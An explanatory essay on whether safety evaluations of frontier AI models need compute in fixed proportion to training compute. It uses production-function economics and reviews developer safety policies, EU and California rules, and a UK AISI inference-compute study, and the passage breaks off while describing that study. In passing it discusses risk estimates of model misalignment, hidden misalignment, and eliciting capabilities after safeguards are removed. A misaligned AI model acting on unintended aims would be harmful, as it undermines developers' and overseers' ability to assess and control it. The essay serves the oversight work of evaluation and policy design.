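# Do safety evaluations of frontier AI models need compute in fixed proportion to training?

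## What fixed proportions would mean for safety evaluations

Frontier AI models are the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, and most companies that build them test them for danger before release. These tests, called safety evaluations, measure what dangerous things a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do despite its safeguards. Evaluations take skilled work and computing power, or compute. Training usually takes far more compute, and each generation of models tends to take more to train than the last. Developers and governments therefore have a practical reason to ask whether a company that trains its next model with ten times the compute must also use ten times the compute to evaluate it.

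Economists use a Leontief production function to describe output that needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so more of one input is useless without more of the others. For example, a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame, so extra wheels alone don't make more bicycles. If safety evaluation works the same way, a regulator could write a permanent ratio of evaluation compute to training compute into law, but otherwise the ratio is the wrong thing to monitor.

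### Training, inference and evaluation

Developers first pre-train a frontier model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They then refine the model in post-training, using chosen examples and rewards for good answers. Post-training takes less compute but much more human work. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute (C) is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training.

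Inference is the use of a finished model. The compute it takes varies with the task and how long the user is willing to wait, because current models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers can add a scaffold, software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and extra compute at the time of use, and less from larger models. C therefore predicts a model's abilities less well than it used to, which counts slightly against any rule that scales evaluation to C alone.

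Evaluation compute, E, is mostly inference. Evaluators give the model tasks and grade the results, and they choose how much compute to use on each task. In its August 2026 updates on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it ran its tests for disallowed content and mental health at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the product that way, and its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, to find an upper bound. Each model's training compute is the same in both kinds of test.

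The remaining input is skilled labour, L. People write the tasks, build the scaffolds and read the transcripts. They also do red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the best current red-teaming methods as a mix of automated and manual attacks.

### The Leontief function and its relatives

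With these three inputs the Leontief function is

q = min(C/a, E/b, L/c)

where q is output and a, b and c are the amounts of each input that one unit of output requires. The function picks out the smallest of the three terms, and that term alone sets output. Economists draw such functions with isoquants, lines through all the combinations of inputs that yield the same output. For any two of the inputs here the isoquant is L-shaped. At the corner the inputs match, and anywhere along the arms one of them is partly idle.

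Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unit of output takes 1,000 units of training compute (C), 1 unit of evaluation compute (E) and 2 units of labour (L), so that output is q = min(C/1000, E, L/2). A developer with C = 10,000, E = 5 and L = 20 has terms of 10, 5 and 10, so its output is 5. Doubling C raises the first term to 20 but leaves output at 5. Doubling E instead brings all three terms to 10, which doubles output. No input is then wasted, and the ratio of evaluation compute to training compute is 1 to 1,000. A Leontief producer that wastes nothing keeps that ratio at every scale.

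The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. John Hicks (1932) and Joan Robinson (1933) introduced it independently, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs for a one percent change in the rate at which one can replace the other at constant output. A firm that minimises its costs sets that rate equal to the inputs' relative prices, so the elasticity also measures how much the firm's mix of inputs changes when relative prices change. The Leontief function has an elasticity of zero.

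Zero is one end of a scale. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces the usual way of writing the whole scale to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, with equal weights on the three terms, is

q = [⅓(C/a)^ρ + ⅓(E/b)^ρ + ⅓(L/c)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

and its elasticity is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1 the function is a plain average, and any input can stand in for any other. As ρ falls towards minus infinity the smallest term comes to dominate, and the limit is the Leontief function with what Minneapolis Fed's *The CES Production Functions* describes as isoquants at right angles. In between, as ρ approaches zero, lies the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the terms instead of adding them. With equal weights it is their geometric mean, and the developer above gets the cube root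 of 10 × 5 × 10, about 7.9. Doubling C alone now raises output to 10.

| Function | Elasticity σ | Output at the start | C doubled | E doubled | C without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| CES, ρ = −4 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| CES, ρ = −1 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 7.9 | 10 | 10 | no ceiling |
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 8.3 | 11.7 | 10 | no ceiling |

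Doubling E, the scarce input, improves results in every row, so an experiment that finds better results with more evaluation compute is consistent with every function in the family. The size of the gain ranges from a doubling in the Leontief case to a fifth with perfect substitutes, but nobody has a natural unit for measuring q. The rows differ more clearly when the plentiful input grows.

A ceiling on output is also poor evidence of fixed proportions. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which applies the CES function to AI research, points out that output has a ceiling whenever ρ is below zero and one input stays fixed. At ρ = −1, the developer in the example can raise output to 10, twice the Leontief figure, but no higher, by adding training compute. So one input can be a bottleneck even when the other can partly replace it. Forethought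 also points out that a producer can't do much with a large increase in one input in the short run, but in the longer run it reorganises production around whatever is abundant. The same applies to evaluation. A team with two weeks before a release may face something close to fixed proportions, but the same team may not if it has a year to build automatic graders.

### What an evaluation produces

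Fixed proportions have no clear meaning here until q is defined, and the obvious definitions fail. If q is a trained model, the inputs are not complements, because the Leontief function gives zero output when E is zero, yet the model still exists and runs. Defining q as a released model also fails. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the document in which developers usually report their safety tests. xAI claimed to have run internal evaluations but gave no details. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 with no published safety tests of its own. A later addition to the post says that Pro is probably the ordinary GPT-5.4 model with more inference compute.

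Complementarity could hold only if the output is a model whose risks the developer knows well enough to decide on its release. System cards are roughly meant to document this knowledge. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It holds this view "with some uncertainty" and chooses safeguards to match. It also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. So q can fall without any change in the inputs, because someone learns that the earlier knowledge was less reliable than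 it seemed.

More evaluation can also change the decision. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach a critical level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, after further tests, the company concluded that Astra does reach that level and needs stronger safeguards during development and before release.

Safety engineers use a more formal version of this output called a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early ones will rest on inability, meaning that the system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. Once models cross them, developers must argue instead that nobody will use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. An inability argument needs capability tests at full effort, while the second argument depends on safeguards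 and so relies on red-teaming. In the Leontief function, b and c therefore change when a model crosses a threshold, even if C has barely changed.

A safety case is hard to treat as a quantity that scales with its inputs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes how assessors can assign a level of confidence to each piece of evidence and use those levels to work out their confidence in the overall claim. Confidence cannot exceed certainty, so it cannot double every time the inputs do. It makes more sense to fix a standard of confidence and ask how much of each input a developer needs to reach it. Fixed proportions are then close to trivial across similar models, since two models need about twice the testing of one. The contested question is whether a single model trained on twice the compute needs twice the evaluation compute to meet the same standard.

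### Need, rule or habit

Evaluation compute could grow in proportion to training compute for different reasons. There may be a technical need for it in the tests themselves, a policy or law may require it, or companies may budget that way out of habit.

A technical need is what the Leontief function describes, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, offer a way to see how special it would be. Their subject is safety spending in general, of which evaluation is one part. Competing developers divide their compute between performance, X, and safety, Y:

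performance = B·X^β

safety = A·Y^α·performance^(−θ)

The exponent θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a safety level proportional to Y^α·X^(−θβ), so holding safety steady requires Y to grow as X^(θβ/α). If α = β = 0.5, as in one of the paper's illustrations, a tenfold increase in performance compute requires a tenfold increase in safety compute when θ = 1, a 3.2-fold increase when θ = 0.5, and a hundredfold increase when θ = 2. Safety compute stays in fixed proportion to performance compute only if α = θβ, and nothing in the model implies that this holds in practice. Jensen and colleagues assume the power law for safety, citing a few benchmarks on which it has held.

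Their model also differs from the Leontief function in that extra performance compute without extra safety compute makes the system less safe. In the Leontief example, doubling C alone only wasted compute. Their model seems more realistic here. If a larger model is less familiar to its evaluators than a smaller one, an unchanged set of tests will leave them knowing less about it, so it is probably optimistic to assume that doubling C alone leaves safety unchanged.

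One could also define the compute that evaluations need as proportional to training compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) does this for AI research in one variant of its CES model, which divides research compute by the compute of a frontier training run. The compute needed for research then grows with the size of the largest models. This makes some sense for research, because many experiments are themselves training runs, but most evaluations are not.

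In practice, the need for evaluation compute may depend on how close a model is to a risk threshold. The comments under *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* quote OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 on a "pro" setting that ran the same model with more inference compute. OpenAI treated its existing safety results as strong proxies and did not repeat the evaluations for that setting, except in biology, where the model was near a risk threshold and extra compute could raise its scores. Training compute was the same for both settings, but OpenAI spent more evaluation compute where the result might change its decision.

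A rule can produce a fixed ratio of evaluation compute to training compute even without a technical need for one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies by an independent evaluator of AI models, finds that they set the timing and frequency of evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Some rules use a compute trigger, which requires a new evaluation when training compute has grown by a set factor but doesn't specify how much compute that evaluation gets.

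*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) illustrates how a fixed proportion can come from spending habits. In its scenario, a company whose AI has automated coding gives 5 percent of its compute to safety research and half to capability research, and customers use the rest. The scenario assumes the 5 percent share and holds it fixed, so when total compute quadruples in a year, safety compute quadruples too. Someone reading the company's accounts would see a constant ratio but could not tell from it how much safety research the company's models require.

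Under these readings, departing from the ratio has different consequences. Suppose a company halves its evaluation compute for a given model. If the ratio was a technical need, the company's conclusions about risk get worse. If it was a rule, the company has broken it, but its conclusions may be as good as before. If it was a habit, perhaps only the company's spending changes.

### What fixed proportions predict

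A Leontief producer who minimises costs buys exactly C = aq, E = bq and L = cq. Several testable things follow:

- The evaluation share E/C equals b/a for small and large models alike.
- A surplus of any one input brings no gain.
- The mix of inputs stays put when their relative prices change.

The constant share is the easiest of these to look up, and it proves the least. A Cobb-Douglas producer with weights u on training compute and v on evaluation compute chooses

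E/C = (v/u) × (price of C / price of E)

which follows from setting each input's marginal product equal to its price, as in the derivation in *Elasticity of substitution*, an online economics note. While the price ratio holds still, so does the share. For a CES producer generally, the ratio of two inputs moves with their relative price raised to the power σ: a fourfold change in relative price shifts the mix fourfold when σ is 1, twofold when σ is 0.5, and not at all in the Leontief case. Training and evaluation both buy chip time, so their relative price has little reason to move. Every function in the table above would then produce a constant evaluation share.

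Labour is the better place to look for a price effect. Suppose the price of an hour of skilled work doubles relative to compute. Under fixed proportions, evaluators use as many hours per unit of compute as before, so labour's share of spending rises. Under Cobb-Douglas, they use half as many hours per unit of compute, and labour's share stays the same. Economists like Cobb-Douglas for this constant share, according to the Minneapolis Fed, which notes that US real wages rose ten- or twentyfold while labour's share of income stayed roughly constant. A constant share of spending in a company's accounts while relative prices are changing is therefore evidence against fixed proportions, though readers could mistake it for evidence in favour.

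A share that drifts from one model to the next is also evidence against the Leontief function, unless the coefficients themselves changed. Graders that need less compute lower b. Better algorithms lower a by letting a developer reach the same ability with less training, which is why some policies measure effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for such improvements. But a Leontief function whose coefficients can change freely will fit any history, so defending it this way requires separate evidence that they changed, and why.

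The remaining test, which looks at surplus evaluation compute, is the sharpest because it needs no price data. Evaluators would hold the model fixed, raise the compute it may use on each task, and see whether they learn anything more. If they keep learning well past the supposed ratio, proportions are not fixed. If they stop learning, the cause could be a shortage of training compute, but it could also be a shortage of hard questions in the test or of people to read the results.

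*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for that last case. The paper is about office work and the jobs market, but the arithmetic also applies to safety evaluations. Software can check a share m of all output, and people check as much of the rest as their limited capacity allows. If m = 0.2 and there are enough people to check half of the remainder, 60 percent of output gets checked. If volume doubles with the same staff, the figure drops to 40 percent. If m = 1, it stays at 100 percent however much volume grows. Labour therefore behaves like a fixed-proportions input only for the work that software cannot take over.

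### The weakest-link argument

People also use a minimum function to think about evaluation for a reason that has little to do with scale. They hold that an assessment is only as good as its worst-covered risk. A company that has exhaustively studied its model's knowledge of biology but never examined its hacking ability does not know whether the model is safe to release, and another month on biology will not help.

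*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the behaviours and capabilities that matter in a given setting from those that evaluators have adequately characterised. It also notes that showing a system can complete a task gives little evidence of when it will attempt it. In practice, coverage is narrow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that developers typically monitor two to four risk domains, drawn from cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and that most give no reasons for leaving others out. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of companies' tests, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), some entries read only "Not Mentioned".

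*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls this problem the threat-model coverage gap, meaning the difference between the population a test's designers had in mind and the population that uses the system. The harms that tests miss as a result are concentrated in languages other than English and in deployments outside the West. The paper compares this with medicine, where researchers long left women out of clinical trials, and with cryptography, where attackers bypassed the mathematics through physical side channels. In each of its cases, the remedy came from evaluators outside the original community rather than from sharper versions of the existing tests.

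But the complements in this argument are risk areas. Suppose there are four, and each needs one unit of evaluation compute to reach the standard, for a total of four units. A developer who uses 3.4 units on biology and 0.2 on each of the others has used all four, but the assessment as a whole reaches only 20% of the standard. The total needed doesn't depend on training compute, so discovering a fifth risk area would raise it to five units for small and large models alike.

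The minimum is too strict in one respect, since areas differ in how much harm they could do, and thin coverage of a minor risk should not fail an otherwise thorough assessment. An average that gives heavy weight to the worst dangers would be closer to how a sensible release decision works. Neither rule by itself links evaluation compute to model scale. For that link to exist, larger models would have to open up new areas of risk, or make existing ones take more compute to test, in step with their training compute.

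## What company policies and laws require

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each committed to re-evaluating their models whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. Their current policies have no such factor. The EU's AI Act uses training compute to determine which models need thorough evaluation, but lets the developer decide how large the evaluation should be. Neither the Act nor any of these company policies, old or new, fixes the ratio of evaluation compute to training compute, although Anthropic's first policy came close.

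### The first compute triggers

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter security and safeguards than the one below. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It wanted a warning before any model in training reached ASL-3, so it committed to test for the next level's dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

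The factor of four was part of a safety margin. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model reached the level of capability that worried the company, and it aimed for a gap between the two equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Suppose a model falls just short of triggering the warning in one round of tests. By the next round, with four times the effective compute, it triggers the warning but would still need a further 1.5-fold increase to reach the dangerous level. Training could continue through that increase while the evaluators worked. Anthropic added that higher safety levels might justify testing at every doubling.

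OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), called for evaluations at every doubling of effective compute and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had the longest interval. Google aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It also planned tests that would trigger a warning before a model came within a factor of six, in effective compute, of a dangerous level. Since the interval between evaluations was also a factor of six, a model that fell just short of triggering the warning could be at the dangerous level by the next evaluation.

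Three companies with much the same problem chose factors of 2, 4 and 6, and the numbers seem to be based more on judgement than on measurement. On its web page of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in one risk area it had not designed its evaluations to establish its sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions instead.

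### How often and how much

A compute trigger sets only the frequency of evaluation. If training compute grows from C₀ to C₁ and the trigger has the factor m, the number of new rounds is the whole-number part of

log(C₁/C₀) / log m

If compute grows a hundredfold, from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and we ignore better algorithms for now, the formula gives 6.6 with m = 2, so the developer runs six rounds. With m = 4 the developer runs three rounds, and with m = 6 it runs two. Another hundredfold rise, to 10^29 FLOP, roughly doubles those totals, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of compute.

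The evaluation share depends on how much compute each round of evaluation uses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer used 10^22 FLOP to evaluate its model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a share of 0.1%. Later rounds could each use the same 10^22 FLOP, or 0.1% of the training compute reached by then.

| Trigger | Rounds by 10^27 | Rounds by 10^29 | Share at 10^27, equal rounds | Share at 10^27, growing rounds |
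|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6 | 13 | 0.006% | 0.13% |
| 4x | 3 | 6 | 0.003% | 0.08% |
| 6x | 2 | 5 | 0.002% | 0.04% |

Evaluation compute falls sharply as a share of training compute under every trigger if each round of evaluations uses the same amount. If the rounds grow, the share stays within a factor of about two and a half of its starting value, but only because the example makes each round proportional to training compute.

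Repeating the same tests on each new model would fall between the two cases, because larger models take more compute to run. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times larger. If the compute needed to run a model grows in proportion to its size, the same tests take 2 to 2.5 times as much compute on the new model. If the whole sixfold increase comes from extra training compute, evaluation compute as a share of training compute falls by more than half at each trigger.

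Better algorithms further weaken the link between evaluations and training compute. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold increase in effective compute. If that happened every year, effective compute would grow 81-fold in two years, enough to trigger three rounds of evaluation under a 4x rule. Training compute would grow only ninefold, enough for one round. Anthropic also tracked effective compute through measured performance, such as a model's error in predicting unfamiliar text, so even in 2023 the trigger was indirectly tied to capability.

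At that ninefold yearly pace, the time between triggers would be about four months under a 2x rule, seven and a half months under a 4x rule and ten months under a 6x rule. A three-month time limit would be shorter than all of these. The 4x rule would trigger sooner than the three-month limit only if effective compute grew more than 256-fold in a year.

Triggers matter more inside a single large training run. Suppose a company last evaluated a model at 10^25 FLOP and now trains one to 10^27 at a steady rate over 100 days, with the same methods. A 4x rule calls for tests on days 4, 16 and 64. A 2x rule adds days 2, 8 and 32, and a 6x rule gives only days 6 and 36. Testing at these intervals is a sensible way to avoid surprises, and probably what the triggers were best at. But it puts most of the tests early in the run, when testing takes the fewest resources and the model is least like the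 finished one. Under the 6x rule, almost two thirds of the run comes after the last test.

### One percent for elicitation

Anthropic's first policy defined an ASL-3 model as one that could do certain dangerous things either immediately or after extra work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. This extra work was elicitation, which means using fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and better prompts to bring out a model's full ability. To rule out ASL-3, an evaluator therefore had to consider what the model could do after that much elicitation. Anthropic later summarised the old method as "using 1% of compute for elicitation".

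If the 1% is read as a budget, it sets elicitation compute in fixed proportion to training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would get 10^23 for elicitation, and one trained with 10^27 would get 10^25. Together with the 4x trigger, this is the closest that any of the three companies has come to writing down a Leontief rule.

The 1% figure came from a worry about theft. Anthropic reasoned that someone who stole a model could almost certainly fine-tune away its safeguards for less than 1% of what it cost to train. That is a good reason to test a model without its safeguards, but a weaker reason to scale the test with the training run, because a thief's budget doesn't depend on the model's training cost. If a criminal group can spend $1 million on a stolen model, a test budget of 1% is right for a model that cost $100 million to train and ten times too high for one that cost $1 billion.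 A government could spend more than 1% of the training cost on either model.

Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, after thirteen months, saying that specific methods may go out of date as research moves on. It instead required evaluators to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The new standard is vaguer and hard for outsiders to check, but it ties the effort to what attackers can do, which seems closer to what an evaluation has to establish.

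Other parts of the 2023 policy did not scale with compute. Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic expected to need at least "many dozens of hours" of red-teaming by world-class experts in each topic area. This minimum would be the same for a model ten times the size. The policy also allowed testing in stages, so that a model that did badly on a simple multiple-choice test would skip the more thorough evaluation. The amount of testing a model needed would then depend on how it scored in the early stages.

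### What replaced the triggers

The same October 2024 revision kept the 4x trigger but lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. According to Anthropic, the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. It also reported that its most recent evaluations had finished three days late, and that the delay had let the teams improve their elicitation. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

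Anthropic's account suggests that those techniques were missing because of limited time and attention, and the remedy was a longer interval. A shortage of chips could in principle also explain their absence, since they use more inference compute. This is one company's description of its own shortcomings, but if it is right, a rule that doubled the evaluation teams' compute without changing the deadline would have helped them little.

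Early in 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had begun to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. The company could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but these tests alone couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. More compute might have let the company run more of the quick tests, but those were no longer informative.

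Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has no compute trigger. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and the riskier ones it uses internally. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It has 30 days to do the same for an internal model that it judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

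Risk Reports also make it harder to assign evaluation compute to a particular model, because Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment partly on the claim that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. If knowledge carries over in this way, part of the evaluation of a new model has already been done. A Leontief function that requires b units of evaluation compute for every model doesn't account for this. The carry-over could also fail when it matters, with a model that differs sharply from its predecessors.

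Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the model needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or clearly better performance, and Google believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. To decide whether a version needs one, staff review its origin, size and general benchmark scores after post-training, and they may also run a lighter set of warning tests.

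Google's rules for timing these assessments contain no compute multiple. Google may test more often if the pace of progress suggests that its safety margin has become too small. It also aims to use scaffolding and inference compute "appropriate" to the threat, but gives no amount. The framework now has a second tier of risk thresholds below the critical ones, called tracked capability levels, which adds evaluation work regardless of the model's size. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses that model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks against both tiers.

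OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also leaves out the doubling rule. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. OpenAI screens first with automated tests and adds "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming, where it wants stronger evidence. In May 2026 it published a separate governance framework for California and EU legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

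Anthropic and Google both have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI development, and both accept evidence for them that no benchmark run, however large, could produce. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Google allows itself to judge its thresholds for automated AI research partly from its own progress at speeding up that research. It argues that outsiders are unlikely to put significantly more effort into such research than a frontier company does, so the company's own experience is a fair guide.

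### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP is in the same legal category as one trained with 2 × 10^25. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has a similar threshold at 10^26 FLOP. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them decide how much testing to do.

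The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) details the European duties. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the company's public summary of how it meets the Code.

Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. Before then, they run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they define themselves. These can be based on training compute, elapsed time, stage of development, inference compute, or the users or tools the model has access to. A company could therefore comply with the Code by using either the old 4x rule or a monthly calendar. The trigger points again determine how often the lighter evaluations run.

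For the full evaluations, the Code calls for "adequate compute budgets", large enough for long, parallel and repeated runs, but gives no number. A number would be hard to choose, since a model's measured ability depends on how much text it may produce on each attempt, and the useful amount varies by task. But without one, a company and a regulator can disagree about what is adequate with neither being plainly wrong.

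The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. This minimum is the same for a model at the threshold and for one with a hundred times the training compute. If a company gives its evaluators the same number of chips for that period each time, evaluation compute grows only as fast as the chips improve.

The elicitation standard changes over time. Evaluators must at least match the elicitation that relevant misusers could manage, and must test the model with the scaffolds and tools it is likely to be used with. The compute they need therefore depends on attackers' resources. It rises when a model becomes useful to richer or more skilled attackers, and when compute gets cheaper, because the same budget buys attackers more attempts. Neither change has to match the growth in the developer's training compute.

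The Code links evaluation to capability most clearly in its reduced duties for "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer can compare a new model with an earlier one whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. If the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and no other known difference would increase the risk, some duties no longer apply, including the one to bring in independent external evaluators. The reduction depends on evidence about risk, not on training compute, so in principle a company could train a model with ten times the compute of the old one, find that it was no more dangerous, and be required to do less evaluation. In practice, a model with ten times the compute will usually score higher on some benchmark, so the reduced duties will probably apply mainly to smaller models and modest updates.

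### Proposals for a fixed share

Two well-known proposals are literally proportional, though both concern safety research as a whole, of which evaluation is only a part.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured to date. Because the pledge covered only compute secured by then, the promised amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's compute later grew fivefold, the same amount would be 4% of the new total.

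By May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources also described confusion over whether the pledge meant 5% of the 2023 total each year, or a small amount at first with most of the compute in the fourth year.

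Also in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and many co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. The paper called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. It noted that only an estimated 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety, so a third would be a large shift in priorities. The figure was not derived from the needs of any particular test, and it covers spending on staff as well as chips.

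One argument for a share of this kind is that an outsider with access to the accounts can check it with simple division, without judging the quality of the science. Another is that it is harder to reduce gradually. A manager under pressure to release a model can persuade himself that three weeks of testing are enough this time, and two weeks next time, but a share of 20% has either been met or not. A share also grows with the company, unlike an absolute amount.

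OpenAI's pledge supports only part of this. The pledge was hard to verify because the company hadn't specified a timetable or a way to count the compute, and outsiders learned of the shortfall from departing staff. It also eroded within a year. But because the company had published a number, the complaint was clear. It would be much harder to show that a company had failed to provide "adequate" compute.

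Careful drafting could fix some of the faults. A rule would have to state whether the total includes compute used to serve customers, because otherwise a company's safety share could fall as its product became popular, even if it cut no safety work. The rule would also have to define safety research, because much of the training that makes a model harmless also makes it a better product.

The more serious objection is that a fixed share measures how much compute a company uses, while the purpose of an evaluation is to learn about the model. A company could meet the quota by running last year's tests repeatedly. A company that reached the same confidence with half the compute would have to waste the other half or break the rule. And if evaluations are limited by skilled people or time, as Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests they can be, a compute quota would add a resource the company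 already had enough of.

Disclosure rules might keep what is useful about a fixed ratio without imposing one. If developers had to publish their training compute, along with the compute and hours of skilled work behind each evaluation, outsiders could see when evaluation effort fell relative to training and ask why. Sometimes there would be a good explanation, such as better graders or a model no more capable than the last. But outsiders would have to judge whether the explanation was true, which a fixed ratio wouldn't require.

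## Experiments that vary evaluation compute

Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the company policies specify how much compute an evaluation needs, but researchers can study this directly by giving the same model more compute per task and checking whether its score keeps rising. Many of the public experiments come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Extra compute raised scores a lot on some of its tests and hardly at all on others. Task length is the best guide so far to how much compute a test needs.

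### The AISI study

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks:

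- TerminalBench, which sets jobs to do at a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which sets software engineering problems
- FrontierMath, which sets expert-level mathematics
- HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against doctors' criteria
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which asks expert questions from many fields

The researchers ran five attempts per task under each of two conditions, nearly 24,000 attempts in total. They added earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity tests, which covered an overlapping set of models.

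Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Evaluators often limit compute by capping how many tokens a model may use on one attempt. In the main experiment, the cap was 5 to 30 million tokens, which the researchers estimated to be 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the smallest limit among the six was 200,000 tokens. After 130,000 tokens, the software therefore replaced the older part of the record with a summary that the model wrote, which is called context compaction. Models could also submit an answer, think again and submit another, up to 999 times. The software ended the attempt if a model gave three equivalent answers in a row.

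In one condition, the model received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer. Such feedback is realistic when a user can check the result, for example by seeing whether code runs.

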